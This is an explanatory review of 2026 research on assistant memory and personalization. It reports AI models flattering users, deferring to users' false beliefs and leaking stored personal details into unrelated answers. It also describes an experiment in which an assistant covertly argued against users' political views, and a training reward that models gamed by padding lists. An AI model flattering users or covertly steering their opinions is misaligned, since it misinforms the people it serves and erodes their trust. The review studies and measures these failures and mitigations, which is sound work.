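Six models scored 26% to 61% lower overall with memory than without it, across four memory systems. With simple retrieval, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting false statements fell from 81 to 39 out of 100. Its score for leaving personal details out of unrelated answers fell from almost 100 to 78 with simple retrieval and to 38 with a more elaborate system that summarizes the user. The memory systems also returned records even when none was relevant. Relative to length, the models then gave the retrieved memories more than twice as much attention (the weight a network puts on each part of its input) as the question.

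The overall drop overstates the harm. A model without memory has no personal information to bring up, so it automatically scores nearly 100 on irrelevance. An assistant that has someone's hobby in memory should give that person somewhat similar answers about it, but the test counts this as repetition. The lower resistance to false statements is harder to justify.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported even higher failure rates. The researchers gave 18 models a list of memories, ten on average, followed by a question. In 200 cases they tested whether memories from one part of the user's life would leak into another, and in 200 more they tested whether the model would defer to the user's stored beliefs. The median model failed 53% of the leakage cases and 97.8% of the sycophancy cases. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 4% and 59% respectively. In another 100 cases, which required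 the model to use a memory, the median failure rate was 16.5%.

These rates don't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong. A search algorithm had looked for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and the researchers kept the ones that also worked on other models. They also let each model answer three times and counted the case as a failure if any of the answers was bad. If a model gives a bad answer with probability p and the three attempts are independent,

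failure rate = 1 − (1 − p)³

A 97.8% failure rate then still means bad answers about 72% of the time, or more if some cases are much harder than others. When the researchers swapped in memories from other cases, leakage fell to between a half and a twelfth of its previous rate, so the failures depend on which memories the model has, not just on whether it has any.

### Does the profile have to fit?

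Both benchmarks use invented questions and mostly invented users. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected real chat histories from 38 students at US colleges, who each sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong each time. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

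| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with a memory profile | Change with the chat history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | +2 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | Not significant | +25 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profiles were summaries of the same histories, but they had a much larger effect in three models. They came with an instruction to personalize, which Jain and colleagues suspect matters more than the information the model has. Two other results support this. A more accurate picture of the student's personality made no significant difference in the two models tested for it, and conversations about unrelated subjects raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Llama figures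 are the least reliable, because the researchers had to discard 38% of the students' histories after the model responded to them with gibberish.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether any profile, regardless of its content, makes models more likely to agree with a user. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each containing a claim the researchers had labeled as false, contested or impossible to verify. They then placed different material before the message and measured how often 14 models agreed with claims they should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

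| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 points |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
| Personal conversations without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| A long technical conversation | −1.45 points |
| The user's own profile, then the technical conversation | +2.42 points |

All 14 models agreed more with a matching profile, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Personal conversations raised agreement even when they came from a different user, which suggests that a personal tone has an effect of its own. The user's attitude mattered more than either the profile match or the tone. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of the time with users who seemed open to it.

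The two studies differ on unrelated text, which increased sycophancy in some of the models Jain and colleagues tested but slightly reduced it on average in the larger study. The tasks may explain the difference, because someone who asks "Was I wrong?" invites reassurance, while a false claim gives the model something definite to correct. The larger study also used messages designed to elicit agreement with a particular user, so its 7 points measure how sensitive the models are, not how often the problem occurs in use.

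### Where the pull toward agreement comes from

Sycophancy may begin in human preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the preferred and rejected answers in three datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But on false moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's participants slightly favored the less agreeable one.

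Pooling everyone's choices averages over people who enjoy agreement and people who don't. A separate reward model for each user could instead learn which users like agreement and reward flattery for those most drawn to it. The researchers did not train a model on these choices, so this remains a conjecture.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the scores of AI judges. Another model wrote grading rules for 20 attractive-sounding values, such as supportiveness. The rule for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." After 1,000 training steps, the model trained under these rules agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than under rules that favored the opposite values. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to have this effect. With randomly chosen values, the difference was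 sometimes reversed.

### One conversation with a like-minded chatbot

A separate question is whether flattering answers change the people who read them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 US Democrats and Republicans discuss a political issue of their choice with a chatbot. The chatbot claimed to belong to either the participant's party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. Participants rated both parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) before and after the conversation, which lasted up to four exchanges. On average, they rated their own party 47.5 points warmer than the other. The table compares each chatbot with the like-minded one.

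| Chatbot | Warmth gap between the parties | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −0.80 |
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −0.28 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | −0.71 |

People who talked to the like-minded chatbot ended with the widest gap between their feelings toward their own party and the other party, and they liked the conversation best. The gap was smaller with an own-party chatbot that disagreed, because people became cooler toward their own party, and with an other-party chatbot that agreed, because they became warmer toward the other party. The result for the other-party chatbot that disagreed is doubtful, since it disappeared when the researchers counted only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

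This is not evidence of an echo chamber. The study had no comparison group that skipped the conversation, so the like-minded chatbot may have left people as hostile as they were before. Compared with the other groups, it also had no detectable effect on how extreme their positions on the issue were. After at least four weeks, all but one of the differences between groups had disappeared. Kim and colleagues do show how a company could drift toward building like-minded assistants, because users would rate them highest.

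### What personal information adds to persuasion

Another fear is that an assistant could use what it knows about people to change their minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked to models instructed to persuade them on a political issue. Some models had personal information, such as the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it. The researchers put this information in the prompt, trained models on it, or used it in a reward model that picked the most persuasive reply.

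Personalization increased the change in opinion by 0.43 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) and never by more than 1 point. A model told to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and telling it to focus on facts and evidence added another 2.3. This suggests that giving a model a user's profile makes it only slightly more persuasive. But each model argued for a position the researchers had chosen, in a single conversation. The results may not apply to an assistant that agrees with someone for a year, since it doesn't have to persuade them of anything.

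### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closest to everyday use. The researchers built their own assistant and recruited registered voters from three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. People who already used AI could bring a summary of their preferences from their previous assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups for eight weeks. One group's assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified assistant, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

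Covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. The effect on support for a payment of $1,500 a month was 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) for covert argument and 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) for the open conversation. The covert effect is hard to distinguish from zero, and weekly surveys showed no sign that it accumulated.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw a mention, even though the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity isn't the full explanation, because even among people who did receive an argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and those whose earlier chats had offered more openings were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably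 much weaker than a sustained argument. Participants also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

The assistant always argued against the user, so the experiment did not measure reinforcement, and its small effect can't be assumed to apply there. Reinforcement could have a stronger effect, because people accept welcome claims more readily and a sycophantic assistant agrees on every subject the user raises. It could also have a weaker one, because someone who already supports a policy has little room to support it more. How often users raise politics would limit both effects. Velez and colleagues cite a count by Anthropic in which 5.75% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, policy or social issues.

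The same design could settle the question if one group received a personalized assistant and another an ordinary one. The main estimate had a standard error of 0.018. A study usually has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error, so an experiment of this size could probably detect hardening of 0.05 standard deviations. Researchers would need to ask people how certain they are as well as what they think, since people can become more certain of a view without changing it.

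### When populations drift apart

Even if studies proved that individual views harden, it would not follow that groups drift apart. Suppose two groups stand at 40 and 60 on a 100-point scale. If personalized assistants push everyone 1 point further in the direction they already lean, the gap grows from 20 to 22. If everyone instead uses the same assistant, which pulls them a tenth of the way toward its own position of 50, the groups move to 41 and 59, and the gap shrinks to 18.

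The second outcome is less polarized, but one company's default has shifted everyone's views. None of these experiments measured how the distance between groups changes when people use personalized assistants for a long time. Kim and colleagues measured how far apart people think the parties are, and a single conversation changed that perception for less than about a month. These experiments therefore don't directly support the claim that personalized AI is splitting populations or the claim that it is harmless.

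### Respecting users or sheltering them

The subject partly determines whether adapting an answer to the user is a fault. Jain and colleagues asked their students to rate how well explanations of political issues matched their views. On average, explanations written with a student's chat history matched no better than those written without it. They matched better only when the model had correctly guessed the student's politics, and then by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. The researchers call this perspective sycophancy, but it is also close to what steerable pluralism requires.

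One argument for personalization is that unpersonalized answers aren't neutral. Zhang and colleagues found that they usually reflect secular values, so a religious parent who asks for advice may get an answer based on someone else's values. An assistant that knows who is asking can correct this.

The case against personalization is that it can remove the disagreement that pluralism was meant to preserve. Suppose that 60% of users hold one view on a contested question and 40% hold another. An assistant that repeats each user's own view matches the population exactly and pleases everybody, but nobody reads the opposing argument. An auditor who pooled all the answers would find both views in the right proportions, and would notice the loss only by looking at what each user receives.

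These arguments apply to different kinds of question. Personalization is easy to defend when it means learning that someone likes short answers, hard to defend when it means telling people what they want to hear about a medical treatment, and somewhere in between when it involves values. Most proposed limits try to let a profile affect some parts of an answer but not others.

### Filtering out irrelevant memories

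One way to limit over-personalization is to withhold memories unrelated to the question. Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only memories whose similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 60% cut leakage from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But failures to use a needed memory rose from 20% to 97%, so the filter worked mainly by withholding memories whether or not they were needed. When another model selected the memories instead, leakage fell only to 31%, missed memories rose only from 19% to 27%, and sycophancy hardly changed.

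Hu and colleagues found the same trade-off in five methods that review or compress memories after retrieval. The methods that improved scores most, by up to 20%, often made the assistant worse at remembering, by up to 8.5%. No method brought a model with memory back to the level it reached without memory.

Filtering memories works poorly against sycophancy because the memory that misleads a model is often relevant and true. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested models on cases where every memory was true and related to the task. The models' accuracy fell from 96.0% without memories to 77.3% with them, and every answer that changed from correct to wrong followed the memory.

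### Changing the style but not the facts

Ning and colleagues give the example of an assistant with a stored memory that the user is a cardiologist. If the user asks about a new treatment guideline, the assistant should use professional terms and skip the basics. If the user prefers treatment A for a patient but the evidence supports treatment B, the memory may still shape the wording, but the user's profession is no reason to recommend A.

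Their method, MemAdapter, keeps the retrieved memories and limits what each one may influence:

1. For each memory, the model imagines different tasks in which it might come up and notes what it could and couldn't justify in each.
2. The model reads the actual question and writes an instruction for each memory, such as "may affect the level of detail but not the choice of treatment."
3. It writes the answer, records what supports each main part, and checks that no memory has exceeded its instruction.

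Across five memory systems, MemAdapter reduced the sycophancy failure rate on PersistBench from 76.5–82% to 51–58.5%. Instructing the model not to be sycophantic left the rate at 67.5–79.5%. Even with MemAdapter, the model still failed more than half of these deliberately difficult cases. Failures to use a needed memory rose with three of the memory systems and fell with two. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gained less on another benchmark, and with three of the systems it got worse at using memories for legitimate personalization. MemAdapter also requires extra reasoning for each answer before the user sees anything.

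The line between style and facts is not always clear. Leaving out a risk because the user seems anxious is a choice about style, but it also changes what the user knows. The chatbot in the earlier Pell Grant example would never say anything false about the grant, but what it left out would still hurt poorer students.

### Training a model to show several views

On contested questions, an assistant can show every user a range of reasonable views, an approach called Overton pluralism. When a developer asks for this in the prompt, models tend to leave views out. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained models to give a range of views without being asked.

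They started from a dataset of everyday moral situations, each with at least five views that a language model had written and people had reviewed. The model in training writes several answers to each situation. Every answer contains a list of views and a readable summary, and earns

reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + up to 0.2 for correct format

Coverage is the share of reference views that the answer includes, and uniqueness is the share of the answer's listed views that are distinct. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above their group's average.

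Suppose there are five reference views on giving a child a smartphone. An answer lists four views. Three match different reference views, and the fourth nearly repeats one of those three. The answer's coverage is 3/5 and its uniqueness 3/4, so it scores 0.9 + 0.225 ≈ 1.13 before the format bonus, though the real system awards these points in steps. A separate model judges the matches, and each reference view can count only once, so repeating a popular view gains nothing. Without the uniqueness term, answers kept getting longer because the model padded its lists to raise coverage.

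On the study's own test, a trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 47.2 out of 100. The same model without this training scored 27.3 when asked for several views, and GPT-5.4 scored 39.2. On an outside benchmark, also called OP-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the trained model, 0.441 against 0.428. The training therefore transfers to new questions, though part of the model's advantage on the study's own test probably comes from learning what that test's reference lists look like. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that those lists may lean toward the values of majority groups.

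The reward counts views whether or not the question is contested, so a developer still has to prevent false balance on questions that evidence has settled. The study also measured only what the answers contain, and a user may skip to the view they already hold. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that some users would rather have an assistant that agrees with them.

### Bounds that no user can change

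Another proposal is to fix some behavior for everybody and allow personalization only within those bounds. In a system that chooses among several drafts, the rule could be

answer = the draft with the highest r_u(x, y) among those with s(x, y) ≥ t

Here r_u is the user's own reward, s is a safety or accuracy score that is the same for all users, and t is the minimum allowed value of s. Suppose a flattering draft has a personal reward of 3 and an accuracy score of 0.4, while a candid one has 2 and 0.9. The flattering draft has the higher reward, but setting t to 0.8 rules it out, so the user gets the candid one.

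The shared score should come from a separate model. Dong and colleagues found that training a reward model on individual users' choices can make it worse at judging safety and reasoning, so a bound that relied on the personal model could weaken as that model learned. Neither OP-Bench nor PersistBench measures how well such bounds hold.

Someone also has to choose s and t. If the shared score comes from pooled preferences, unfamiliar religious or political answers may get low scores. The rule would then withhold the answers that personalization was supposed to give minorities.
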